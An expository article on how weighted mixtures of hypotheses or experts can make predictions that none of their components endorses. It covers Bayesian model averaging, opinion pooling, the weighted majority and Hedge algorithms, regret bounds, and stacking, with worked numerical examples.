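# Predictions of a weighted mixture that none of its hypotheses makes

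## Weighted mixtures and what it means for a hypothesis to endorse a prediction

A weighted mixture combines the predictions of many hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for what may happen next and has a weight that depends on how well it has fitted the evidence so far. The mixture's prediction is the weighted average of these probabilities. Statisticians call the Bayesian form "Bayesian model averaging". Machine-learning researchers combine classifiers in the same way, and philosophers study the same averaging as a way to merge the opinions of people who disagree.

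The average is itself a prediction, and it can differ from the prediction of every hypothesis in the mixture. How often that happens depends on what counts as "the same prediction". The phrase has at least four meanings, which give different answers even in very small examples.

### From hypotheses to a mixture

Here, a hypothesis is anything that assigns probabilities to observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) treats "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" as near synonyms, because a predictor needs only a probability distribution from each. Its examples include a fair coin, which gives heads probability 0.5 whatever came before, and a deck of cards in a fixed order, which gives a single card probability 1 at every turn. "Component" means any single hypothesis, expert, model or program in a mixture.

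Every component starts with a prior probability, the share of belief it has before any data arrive. It also has a likelihood, the probability that it gave to the data that did arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each component and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

wᵢ = (priorᵢ × likelihoodᵢ) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all components)

The result is the component's posterior probability, which is its weight in a Bayesian mixture. *Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, illustrates the rule with a cancer test. In the population, 0.8% have the disease, and the test is positive for 98% of those who have it and 3% of those who do not. For a patient with a positive result, prior times likelihood is 0.008 × 0.98 = 0.0078 for "cancer" and 0.992 × 0.03 = 0.0298 for "no cancer". Dividing each product by their sum gives weights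 of 0.21 and 0.79. The positive result multiplies the weight of "cancer" by about 26, but "no cancer" still has the larger weight.

With the weights in hand, the mixture's probability for an outcome y is

P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + w₂P₂(y) + … + wₙPₙ(y)

where Pᵢ(y) is the probability that component i gives to y. There is another road to the same number. One can average the components' probabilities for whole sequences of data, using the prior weights, and then work out what that average implies for the next observation given the ones already seen. The two calculations agree, because conditioning on the data multiplies each component's share by exactly its likelihood. Neither of them ever chooses a hypothesis. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes this as going directly to the probability of the next symbol, without first identifying a true or even a useful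 model.

The components of a mixture can also be people. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, begin with three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be gone by 2030 at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Equal weights give 0.5. Weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, with the smallest for the epidemiologist who doesn't work on polio itself, give 0.46. These weights represent competence, whereas a posterior weight is the probability that a hypothesis is true. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem of Howard Raiffa's that connects the two. Suppose that a group's opinion is a weighted average of its members' opinions both before and after some evidence arrives, and that the group and its members all update by Bayes' rule. Then each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that member had given to the evidence, which is also the formula for posterior weights.

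### Probability values

A component endorses a prediction when it makes the same prediction, which for a probability means giving the same number. The mildest way for a mixture to depart from its components is to give a number that none of them gives. The mixture of the three epidemiologists' views puts eradication at 0.5, but none of the three does. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use a panel of climate experts whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their equal-weight average is also 0.5, but the middle expert holds that opinion. It is ordinary and mostly harmless for a mixture to give a number that no component endorses, just as a family's average height may not be the height of any member.

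But the average always lies within the range of its components' probabilities. Let M be the highest probability that any component gives to y. Because every term wᵢPᵢ(y) is at most wᵢM and the weights add up to one, P(y) is at most M. The same argument with the lowest probability gives a lower bound. Elkin and Pettigrew call this property boundedness.

If every component gives y probability zero, the mixture does too. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so P(y) is never below wᵢPᵢ(y), a property that Rathmanner and Hutter call dominance. Any component with positive weight that leaves y possible therefore keeps it possible in the mixture. So when each hypothesis gives one answer probability 1, their mixture normally gives no answer probability 1.

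When the components of a mixture are people, it isn't obviously good for the mixture to stay within the range of their opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss the philosopher David Christensen's case of a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of it. Averaging lowers the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, yet the colleague's view seems like a reason to be more confident. That intuition is sound if the two doctors have separate evidence. Rival hypotheses do not provide separate evidence like this. They are all assessed against the same data, at most one of them is true, and the weights already reflect those data.

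The limit also applies only to this kind of average. Geometric pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to sum to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew give a case of two people who both assign 0.5 to "no rain" but disagree about heavy and light rain. Geometric pooling puts "no rain" slightly above 0.5, whereas a weighted mixture would leave it at 0.5.

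### Top picks

A predictor's top pick is the outcome to which it gives the highest probability. Take two components with equal weights and three possible outcomes:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Component B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Equal mixture | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The most probable outcome is x under A and z under B, but under the mixture it is y, which comes second in both A and B. A, B and the mixture all give y a probability of 0.4, so both components endorse that probability, but neither endorses y as the most probable outcome. Averaging halves the probabilities of x and z, because each has support from only one component, and leaves the probability of y unchanged.

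This also holds for some unequal weights. If A has weight w, the mixture gives x probability 0.6w and z probability 0.6(1 − w), so y remains the most probable outcome as long as w is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the outcomes are independent draws, observing y leaves the weights unchanged because A and B both assign it probability 0.4. But observing x even once reduces B's weight to zero and makes x the most probable outcome from then on.

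If every component gives x a higher probability than y, so does the mixture, because it averages their probabilities. So for each rival to the mixture's top pick, some component must give the top pick at least as high a probability as the rival, though it may be a different component for each rival. In the table, y is more probable than z in A and more probable than x in B. A yes-or-no question has only one rival outcome, so some component must share the mixture's top pick, at least as a tie.

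The heaviest hypothesis need not endorse the mixture's prediction. Mitchell gives an example with three hypotheses, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The heaviest classifies a new instance as positive and the other two classify it as negative, so the mixture gives positive 0.4 and negative 0.6. The most probable answer is therefore negative, although the most probable hypothesis gives positive. Mitchell calls a system that always gives the most probable answer a Bayes optimal classifier, and no other method with the same hypotheses and prior knowledge does better on average. In this example, the Bayes optimal classifier is wrong with probability 0.4 and the heaviest hypothesis with probability 0.6.

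Mitchell describes a method that takes little computation and bases every prediction on a single hypothesis. This method, the Gibbs algorithm, draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and uses its prediction. In the example, it answers "positive" 40% of the time, with a 0.6 chance of error, and "negative" 60% of the time, with a 0.4 chance of error, so its overall error is 0.48. Using a single hypothesis can increase the error, but Mitchell cites a result that the expected error is at most twice that of the mixture, provided the true hypotheses turn up as often as the learner's prior implies.

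The most probable outcome is not always the best one to act on. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a test that puts the chance of cancer at 10%. If a missed cancer carries a loss of 1 and needless treatment or further testing a loss of 0.01, then predicting cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and predicting no cancer has one of 0.1. Predicting cancer is therefore the better decision, even though cancer is the less probable outcome. The prediction one should take from a mixture depends on how it will be scored, and the scoring matters even more when there are several questions at once.

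### Sets of answers

Mitchell calls it a "curious property" of the Bayes optimal classifier that its predictions can correspond to a hypothesis that is not in the set. If one takes the weighted vote on every possible instance, the resulting list of labels may not match the list from any single hypothesis in the set. Mitchell says one can view the classifier as working with a different set of hypotheses, which includes comparisons between weighted sums of the original hypotheses' predictions.

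Three yes-or-no questions are enough to produce the effect. Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses predict the answers 110, 101 and 011, where 1 means yes, and each gives its own string probability 1. Two of the three predict yes on each question, so the mixture gives yes a probability of 2/3 each time, and choosing the most probable answer to each question produces 111. But every hypothesis gives 111 probability zero, and so does the mixture, which gives 1/3 to each of 110, 101 and 011 and nothing to the other five strings. These results are consistent because choosing each answer separately does not take into account the probability of the whole string.

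Whether 111 is a good answer depends on the scoring. Whichever hypothesis is true, 111 gets exactly two questions right. The answer 110 gets all three right with probability 1/3 and otherwise only one, for an average of 5/3. Someone who earns a point for each correct answer should therefore give 111, but someone who earns a prize only for a perfect score should not, because 111 never gets all three right.

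The same arithmetic applies to elections, as Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker showed in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1996). In their smallest example, three voters choose Democrats or Republicans for president, senator and representative. Their ballots are DDR, DRD and RDD, so the Democrats win every office by two votes to one, although nobody voted for DDD. In Los Angeles County in November 1990, about 1.8 million voters faced 28 statewide propositions, and none of them voted for the winning combination. Brams and colleagues note that this is not very surprising, since 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers. Their result for three environmental bond propositions on the same ballot is more telling. Fewer than 6% of voters chose the winning combination, yes-no-yes, which came fifth out of eight, well behind yes to all three (26%) and no to all three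 (25%).

The full paradox cannot occur with only two offices and no abstentions, and the same reasoning gives a general condition for hypotheses. Suppose there are m questions, every hypothesis gives definite answers, and on each question the hypotheses that disagree with the majority answer have a combined weight below 1/m. Even if no hypothesis dissents on more than one question, the dissenters' total weight is less than one, so at least one hypothesis matches the majority on every question. With two questions, this condition requires only a bare majority on each. With three, it requires more than 2/3, which the 110/101/011 example just fails to reach. With 28, it requires more than 27/28, or about 96%, so when there are many questions, only near-unanimity on each can guarantee that some hypothesis endorses the whole set.

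### Whole distributions over sequences

Under the strictest standard, a hypothesis endorses the mixture's whole distribution when the two assign the same probability to every possible sequence of observations.

Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a bent coin, one that gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss and one that gives it 0.1. Under each hypothesis the tosses are independent, so the first result doesn't change the probability of heads on the second. In the mixture, heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82, because it shifts the weights from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of two heads in a row is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41, and dividing this by the 0.5 probability of heads on the first toss gives 0.82.

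Many researchers who study group opinion dislike this effect. Weighted averaging does not in general preserve an independence on which all the members agree. Elkin and Pettigrew treat this as a serious failure because it can lead a group to accept a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Dietrich and List doubt that a group needs to preserve independence that is merely accidental. The complaint has little force for a predictor that is weighing rival hypotheses. The tosses are correlated in the mixture because nobody yet knows which coin is being tossed, and a predictor without that correlation could not learn.

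The classic version of the example has a component for every possible bias from 0 to 1, with equal prior density throughout, and the sum in the mixture formula becomes an integral. Rathmanner and Hutter give the derivation. A bias of θ gives any particular sequence of k heads and n − k tails the probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The average of this over all values of θ is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. To get the probability that the next toss is heads, one divides the value for the sequence with one more head by the value for the sequence so far. Almost everything cancels, and what remains is Laplace's rule of succession:

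P(heads next) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the rule gives 9/12, or 0.75. The component with a bias of exactly 0.75 endorses that number. But each bias hypothesis gives heads the same probability on every toss, while the mixture's probability starts at 0.5 and changes with the results. If the tosses came in the order HHTHHHHTHH, the mixture's probabilities for heads were 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.60, 0.67, 0.71, 0.75, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.73 before reaching 0.75. No bias hypothesis makes this series of predictions, because no constant equals both 1/2 and 2/3. The probabilities of sequences also show this. Only a bias of 0.5 matches the mixture's probability for a single head, but that bias gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, while the mixture gives 1/3.

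The bias that fits the tosses best is 0.8, the observed frequency, where the posterior density peaks. The average, 0.75, is lower because more of the weight lies below 0.8 than above it. Under a continuous prior, every exact value has probability zero, before the data and after any amount of them, and only ranges of values can gain or lose weight. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a defect of the uniform prior, because it still gives "all ravens are black" probability zero after a million black ravens.

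Whether any hypothesis endorses a prediction depends on which hypotheses are in the set. A mixture is itself a probability distribution, so anyone can add it to the set as another hypothesis, and that hypothesis endorses every prediction the original mixture made. The set can be small, or as large as the set of all computer programs in Solomonoff induction. The notion of endorsement is useful when a person could read and judge each component individually but could not do the same with the average. Whether the average also predicts better than every component is a separate question.

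### Explaining a mixture by its components

When a prediction comes from one hypothesis, stating that hypothesis explains the prediction. The nearest equivalent for a mixture is explanation by components, which means naming one or more components, their weights and what each predicts. From weakest to strongest, such an explanation can give the heaviest component alone, the few heaviest, or all of them. We can test it by checking whether a reader could use it alone to work out the mixture's prediction, and whether they could also tell what would change that prediction, either new data that shift the weights or a new case on which the components predict differently.

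The mixture's probability for an outcome y, P(y), depends only on the weights and each component's probability for y, not on how the components divide the remaining probability among other outcomes. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, with more than two possible states of the world, weighted averages are the only pooling rules that have this property and also leave unanimous opinions unchanged. To compute a geometric pool's probability for y, a reader would also need the components' probabilities for the other outcomes.

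Mitchell's three hypotheses show how a partial list can fail. The heaviest predicts "positive", but the mixture predicts "negative". Adding one of the others still favors "positive", by 0.4 to 0.3, so only the full list gives the right answer. In general, if the listed hypotheses have total weight W and their weighted probabilities for y add up to S, the mixture's probability for y lies between S and S + (1 − W), because the unlisted hypotheses might all give y probability zero or all give it one. A partial list determines the answer to a yes-or-no question only when this whole interval falls on one side of one half. Listing Mitchell's heaviest hypothesis and one other is not enough, since the probability of "positive" could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

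With components A and B, the full list has two entries and passes both tests. A reader can compute that y gets 0.4 and is the top pick, and can see that the pick will change to x once A's weight passes 2/3. A reader given only one component would predict the wrong outcome. In the case of 111, even the full list is not quite enough. The reader can use it to compute the 2/3 on each question, but to understand why anyone would answer 111, they must also know that each question was voted on separately.

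The coin is a different case. The full list of components is infinite, each component has zero weight on its own, and the best-fitting one gives 0.8 where the mixture gives 0.75. Yet most people can follow the explanation "every bias equally likely at the start, then 8 heads in 10 tosses". With Laplace's rule, it passes both tests: another head would raise the prediction to 10/13, about 0.77, and a tail would lower it to 9/13, about 0.69. The explanation describes how the weights depend on the data without naming any component, and it can be brief because the components form a regular family in which a single number varies. A few thousand components with nothing in common have no such summary, so a reader who sees only the top few can only place the prediction between S and S + (1 − W), an interval that may be wide.

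## When expert-weighting algorithms beat every expert

Computer scientists study weighted mixtures under the name "prediction with expert advice". Each expert is a component of the mixture and may be a person, a program or a fixed rule. In every round, the experts make predictions, and the learner combines them using its current weights, observes the outcome and adjusts the weights. The outcomes can come from any source, even an adversary who knows the weights when choosing them.

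No method can guarantee a small loss under these conditions, so theorists compare the learner with the expert that has the smallest total loss once all the outcomes are in. Regret, the central quantity of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), is the learner's total loss minus that expert's. The best-known theorems set upper limits on regret, which guarantee that the learner does little worse than the best expert but not that it does better. The learner beats every expert only if its regret is negative, and whether that can happen depends on how one counts the loss and how the weights change.

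Suppose three experts, A, B and C, give probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome in each round. Two of them give 0.9 to the outcome that then occurs, and the third gives it 0.1. A is wrong in the first round, B in the second and C in the third, and then the cycle repeats. The table shows the probability that each expert and two mixtures give to the actual outcome. One mixture always keeps equal weights, while the other starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule.

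| | A | B | C | Fixed equal weights | Bayesian weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Round 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.633 | 0.521 |
| Round 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.245 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.254 | 0.081 |
| Log loss per round | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.457 | 0.838 |

The fixed weights beat all three experts by a wide margin. The Bayesian weights only draw level with them.

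### Weighted majority voting

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) analyzes a method for combining the predictions of experts who answer yes or no. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The learner adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. When the learner makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a fixed factor β, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A second version reduces the weights of the wrong experts in every round, even when the learner was right, and the same limits on the learner's mistakes hold.

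To derive the limit, one follows the total weight, which starts at N for N experts. Whenever the learner errs, the wrong experts held at least half of the total, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. Meanwhile an expert with m mistakes still has a weight of at least βᵐ, and the total cannot be smaller than that. After M mistakes by the learner, then, βᵐ ≤ N((1 + β)/2)ᴹ, and taking logarithms gives

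M ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β))

With β = 1/2, the limit is about 2.41(m + log₂N). It depends on N only through the logarithm, so going from a thousand experts to a million raises it by only about 24 mistakes.

If each expert in the rotating example predicts the outcome it considers more probable, two of the three are right in every round. A learner that adjusts the weights only after its own mistakes never makes one, so its weights stay equal. A learner that adjusts them in every round has weights of β, 1 and 1 after the first round and β, β and 1 after the second. In the third round, A and B are right with a combined weight of 2β and C is wrong with a weight of 1, so the learner is right if β is above one half. All three weights are then β, and the cycle repeats. With such a β, this learner also makes no mistakes, although each expert is wrong in a third of the rounds.

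When β is below one half, the second version makes a mistake in every third round, exactly as often as each expert. When β = 0, a single mistake permanently removes an expert, so no experts are left after one cycle.

Over 300 rounds with β = 0.6, each expert makes 100 mistakes and the learner makes none, but the formula guarantees only that the learner makes at most 233. For other sequences, the limit is much closer to the actual number of mistakes. As β approaches 1, the multiplier on the best expert's mistakes falls toward 2, and no deterministic learner can guarantee a multiplier below 2. If one expert always answers yes, another always answers no, and every outcome is the opposite of the learner's answer, the learner errs in every round. One of the two experts errs in each round, so the better of them errs in at most half.

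Littlestone and Warmuth's randomized version removes the factor of two by drawing a single expert by weight for each answer, as Mitchell's Gibbs algorithm does. Its expected rate of mistakes can come arbitrarily close to the best expert's. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth later replaced the powers of β with sums of binomials and obtained a better worst-case limit on mistakes for deterministic learners. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives an optimal randomized rule whose limit on expected mistakes is half that deterministic limit, up to negligible terms.

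In the rotating example, though, the randomized version does worse than the deterministic one. When the weights are equal, a randomly chosen expert is wrong a third of the time. The vote was always right because it used all three experts' answers instead of just one.

### Hedge

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method from yes-or-no answers to any losses between 0 and 1. Their illustration is a gambler who divides a fixed sum among friends before each horse race, giving more to those who have done well. The algorithm, called Hedge, works as follows:

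1. It divides one unit among the N experts in proportion to their weights, which start at 1/N.
2. Each expert i incurs a loss ℓᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. Hedge incurs the average of these losses, weighted by the division it chose.
4. It multiplies each expert's weight by β to the power ℓᵢ.

The proof again follows the total weight. Since β to the power ℓ is at most 1 − (1 − β)ℓ, the total shrinks in each round by at least a factor that depends on Hedge's own loss. By the end it is at most exp(−(1 − β)L), where L is Hedge's total loss. It is also at least as large as the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is L*. Comparing the two gives

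L ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β)

Freund and Schapire used results by Vladimir Vovk to show that neither constant in this formula can be improved without making the other worse. If one knows in advance that L* will be at most K, a suitable choice of β gives L ≤ L* + √(2K ln N) + ln N. Over T rounds, K is at most T, so the regret per round shrinks roughly as √(ln N / T).

A similar argument gives a lower limit on L. Because β^x is a convex function of x, β raised to the average loss in any round is at most the average of β raised to each loss. Multiplying these inequalities over all rounds shows that β^L is at most the average, with the starting weights, of β raised to each expert's total loss. That average is at most β^(L*). Since β is less than 1, L is at least L*. So on any sequence, Hedge with a fixed β does no better than the expert that is best in hindsight.

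If each wrong answer in the rotating example counts as a loss of 1, every expert has a total loss of 100 after 300 rounds. Setting K = 100 gives a β of about 0.87, for which Hedge's loss must be between 100 and 115.9. Its actual loss is 104.6. Weighted majority voting with the same β makes no mistakes. Both methods use the same weights in every round, so the whole difference comes from step 3, where Hedge averages the losses instead of taking the loss of a combined answer.

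### Bayesian mixtures under log loss

A Bayesian mixture does make a combined prediction, and log loss applies to that prediction. Even so, it can't have negative regret. Let x be a whole sequence of outcomes, Pᵢ(x) the probability that expert i gives to it, and wᵢ the expert's prior weight. The mixture's round-by-round probabilities multiply to exactly P_mix(x), the prior-weighted average of the experts' probabilities for x. Therefore

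wᵢPᵢ(x) ≤ P_mix(x) ≤ maxⱼ Pⱼ(x)

The two sides are the dominance and boundedness properties again, applied to the entire history instead of a single outcome. Taking minus the logarithm turns them into limits on total log loss:

L* ≤ L_mix ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

With N equally weighted experts, regret stays between zero and ln N, however long the sequence. This upper limit is far tighter than Hedge's, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Because regret is never negative, the mixture can't beat the best expert. It equals the best expert only if all experts with positive weight give the sequence the same probability, as they do at the end of each rotating cycle. Within a cycle, regret rises to 0.35 after the first round and 0.90 after the second, below the limit of ln 3, or 1.10, and then returns to zero.

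The table's Bayesian column shows how averaging loses its advantage. After two rounds C has been right twice, and its weight has risen from 0.333 to 0.818. C is wrong in the next round, so the mixture gives the actual outcome only 0.245. The mixture's top pick is therefore wrong every third round, just as each expert's is. Bayes' rule multiplies a wrong expert's weight by 0.1 and a right one's by 0.9, which makes the relative penalty for being wrong 1/9. In this example, voting starts to fail once that penalty falls to one half.

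A mixture can still beat any expert chosen in advance. Suppose the earlier bent coin is equally likely to give heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Someone who commits to the 0.9 hypothesis has an expected log loss of 12.0 over ten tosses, because half the time the coin favors tails. The hypothesis that matches the coin has an expected loss of 3.25, and the mixture's is at most ln 2 higher, or 3.94. The best hypothesis depends on the tosses, and using the mixture doesn't require choosing one beforehand. A mixture can have a lower expected loss than every fixed hypothesis even when none of them is true.

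This difference matters because statisticians often claim, as *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) does, that the Bayesian average predicts better than any single model and is optimal in log score. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) state in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that this optimality requires averaging performance over the prior, as though nature had drawn the model and its parameters from it. On any single sequence, though, some model has a total log loss at least as low as that of the mixture as it learns.

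### Why fixed weights can win

The fixed-weight mixture in the rotating example gives each cycle a probability of 0.254, about three times as much as any expert does. This is consistent with the inequality because the mixture is over a different set of hypotheses. The product of the three averages for one cycle expands into 27 terms, one for each way of choosing an expert for each round. Over one cycle, fixed equal weights are therefore the same as a Bayesian mixture of 27 schedules, such as "follow B, then C, then A", each with a prior of 1/27.

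The inequality holds for the schedules. The fixed-weight mixture gives the cycle a higher probability than any of the three experts does, but a lower one than the best schedules do. Eight schedules follow a correct expert in every round. Each gives the cycle a probability of 0.729, and together they supply 85% of the mixture's total. The three schedules that never switch correspond to the original experts, and each gives the cycle a probability of only 0.081.

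Weights fitted on one data set and then frozen for a test are also fixed, so a mixture can beat every model on the test set even if the weights came from Bayes' rule.

For squared error there is an exact formula for the gain. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1995 for ensembles of neural networks. Let the experts predict numbers fᵢ, with weighted average f̄, and let the actual value be y. Then

(f̄ − y)² = Σwᵢ(fᵢ − y)² − Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

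The squared error of the experts' weighted average f̄ equals the weighted average of their squared errors minus their weighted variance around f̄. This follows from writing each expert's error fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it, and taking the weighted average. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from f̄ add up to zero.

In the rotating example, let y be 1 for the outcome that occurs. The experts' squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.81, with an average of 0.277. Subtracting the spread of their forecasts, 0.142, gives the squared error of the average forecast, 0.134. Since the spread cannot be negative, the average forecast's error is never larger than the experts' average error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The average forecast can still do worse than the best expert. If A always gave 0.9 and both B and C always gave 0.1, the spread would still be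 0.142, but the average forecast's error would be 0.401 against A's 0.01. The average forecast beats the best expert only when the spread is larger than the difference between the experts' average error and the best expert's error. The rotating experts all have the same average error over a full cycle, so the average forecast beats each of them by the entire spread.

Log loss behaves similarly because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The fixed mixture's log loss is therefore 0.457, below the experts' average of 0.838. The Bayesian mixture also benefits from averaging within each round, but it keeps moving weight toward the expert that is about to fail. Over the cycle, the harm from these shifts exactly cancels the benefit, so its average log loss equals the experts'. Under squared error, the harm exceeds the benefit, and the Bayesian mixture's average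 error is 0.311, worse than every expert's 0.277.

### Averaging and combination

In 2000 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos compared Bayesian model averaging with other ways of combining models, found that it did worst, and suggested that it might be flawed. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the mistake was to expect the method to combine models. Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses generated all of the data, and it spreads weight across several only because limited data cannot yet tell them apart. Minka calls this "soft model selection".

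Minka's example has three overlapping circles on a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it is inside at least two of them and to class "x" otherwise, and each circle is a hypothesis that labels its own inside "o". Wherever the circles disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so an equal vote is right everywhere. This is a spatial version of the rotating example. But the circles are placed slightly asymmetrically, and the top one fits slightly better than the others. As training data accumulate, Bayesian averaging shifts its weight to that circle and becomes less accurate on the test data. Minka notes that this would happen even if two hypotheses had error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

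The example of the rotating experts is just as fragile. If A gave the true outcome a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.9 when it was right, the odds on A against each of the others would grow by 2.2% per cycle, reaching about four billion to one after a thousand cycles. The Bayesian mixture would then predict almost exactly as A does, while equal weights would still give the true outcome a probability of about 0.63.

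Minka keeps Bayes' rule but changes the hypotheses, making each one a particular weighted combination of the original models. On the circles, this converges to the equal vote. For the rotating experts, it is enough to add the equal mixture of A, B and C as a fourth hypothesis and give all four a prior of 1/4. The new hypothesis has a weight of 0.51 after one cycle and 0.99 after five. The Bayesian mixture then predicts almost as well as the fixed weights, with a total log loss never more than ln 4 above theirs. One of its hypotheses now predicts 0.633, although that hypothesis is an average of the other three.

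### Prediction pools on stock returns

In *Optimal Prediction Pools* (working paper, 2009; *Journal of Econometrics*, 2011), Geweke and Amisano used six models to predict the daily return of the S&P 500 stock index. For each of 7,324 days from December 1976 to December 2005, each model was fitted to the previous 1,250 trading days and gave a probability density for that day's return. A prediction pool is a weighted average of such densities, and the optimal pool has the fixed weights that minimize its total log loss.

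In the simplest model, returns are independent draws from a normal distribution. In the three GARCH models, the variance depends on recent returns, and t-GARCH also allows for more extreme days. In SV, the variance changes randomly, and in HMNM, the market switches among hidden states.

| Model | Total log loss alone | Weight in optimal pool | Rise in pool's loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | 9317.50 | 0.417 | 15.51 |
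| HMNM | 9336.60 | 0.264 | 31.25 |
| SV | 9460.93 | 0 | 0 |
| EGARCH | 9549.41 | 0.319 | 19.47 |
| GARCH | 9574.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 10570.80 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal pool has a loss of 9264.83, 52.67 lower than the best model's. This is equivalent to giving each day's actual return a density 0.7% higher. Nearly all of this small improvement remained when Geweke and Amisano recalculated the weights each day from past data alone, which raised the loss by only 3 points, to 9267.82. Equal weights on the three useful models gave 9265.62, although one has to know which three they are.

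Unlike the pool, Bayesian averaging would have given nearly all the weight to t-GARCH, because t-GARCH's 19-point lead over HMNM corresponds to odds of roughly 200 million to one. EGARCH trails t-GARCH by 232 points, yet it has the second-largest weight in the pool. The best pool of two models combines EGARCH with HMNM and beats t-GARCH by 37 points.

A model's weight does not measure how much it contributes to the pool. Of the three models, t-GARCH has the largest weight, but removing it does the least harm. Removing HMNM, which has the smallest weight, does the most harm because the other models can replace t-GARCH but not HMNM.

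Geweke and Amisano also constructed a two-round example in which the best single model gets no weight in the best pool. One model gives the outcomes densities of 0.4 and 0.4, a second gives 0.1 and 1.0, and a third gives 1.0 and 0.1. The first has the lowest total log loss, 1.83 against 2.30 for each of the others. But an equal pool of the other two gives a density of 0.55 in both rounds, for a total loss of 1.20, and any weight on the first model would lower the density toward 0.4.

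If a pool clearly beats all its members, then none of them can be the true model, and some model outside the pool must predict at least as well as the pool. Geweke and Amisano illustrate how much better that missing model can be. In their simulation, each value comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 if the previous value was positive and mean −1 if it was negative. Two models don't use the previous value, one with a mean of at least 1 and the other with a mean of at most −1. Each has an expected log loss of 1.974 alone, compared with 1.866 for their equally weighted pool and 1.419 for the true process. Pooling closes about a fifth of the gap, and closing the rest requires a model that uses the sign of the previous value.

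### Stacking and its successors

A pool for time series can score each model on its prediction of the next observation. For data without a natural order, Yao and colleagues use stacking. They leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the density each model gives to the missing point. They repeat this for every observation, using an approximation to avoid refitting everything, and then choose the weights that give the left-out points the highest total log density.

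The first test uses data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models have the same variance, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so none is correct. The model with mean 3 is the closest, and its odds over the model with mean 4 grow by a factor of about e^0.1 per observation. After 100 observations the odds are typically about 22,000 to one, and the Bayesian average is nearly identical to the model with mean 3. Stacking keeps a combination of models and predicts better at all but the smallest sample sizes.

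Stacking and Bayesian mixing also respond differently to duplicate models. With 15 observations, Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the model with mean 4 to the list. Each copy had its own share of the prior probability, so the Bayesian mixture moved toward mean 4 and its predictions got worse. Stacking hardly changed, because the copies add no new combinations.

Yao and colleagues found stacking unstable when data are very scarce, and they report that the approximation behind it is poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Combining models also isn't always the best response to uncertainty about them. In *To select or not to select*, Riha et al. (2026) compared an intercept-only model with a fuller one that had the true structure. Over the range of effects they considered, fitting the fuller model gave better expected predictions than selecting one of the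 two, combining them by Bayesian averaging, or stacking them.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace the difference to whether the log loss is taken before or after the models' predictions are averaged. Bayes' rule can be written as choosing the weights that minimize the weighted average of the models' log losses, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They propose minimizing the log loss of the averaged prediction, with the same kind of penalty. For the rotating experts, the average of the log losses over a cycle is 0.838 whatever the weights, so combining the experts doesn't reduce it. The log loss of the average is lowest at equal weights, where it is 0.457. McLatchie and colleagues prove that their weights settle on a single model if it is true and otherwise on the best-predicting mixture. Unlike Bayes' rule, their method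 has no simple rule for updating the weights when a new observation arrives.

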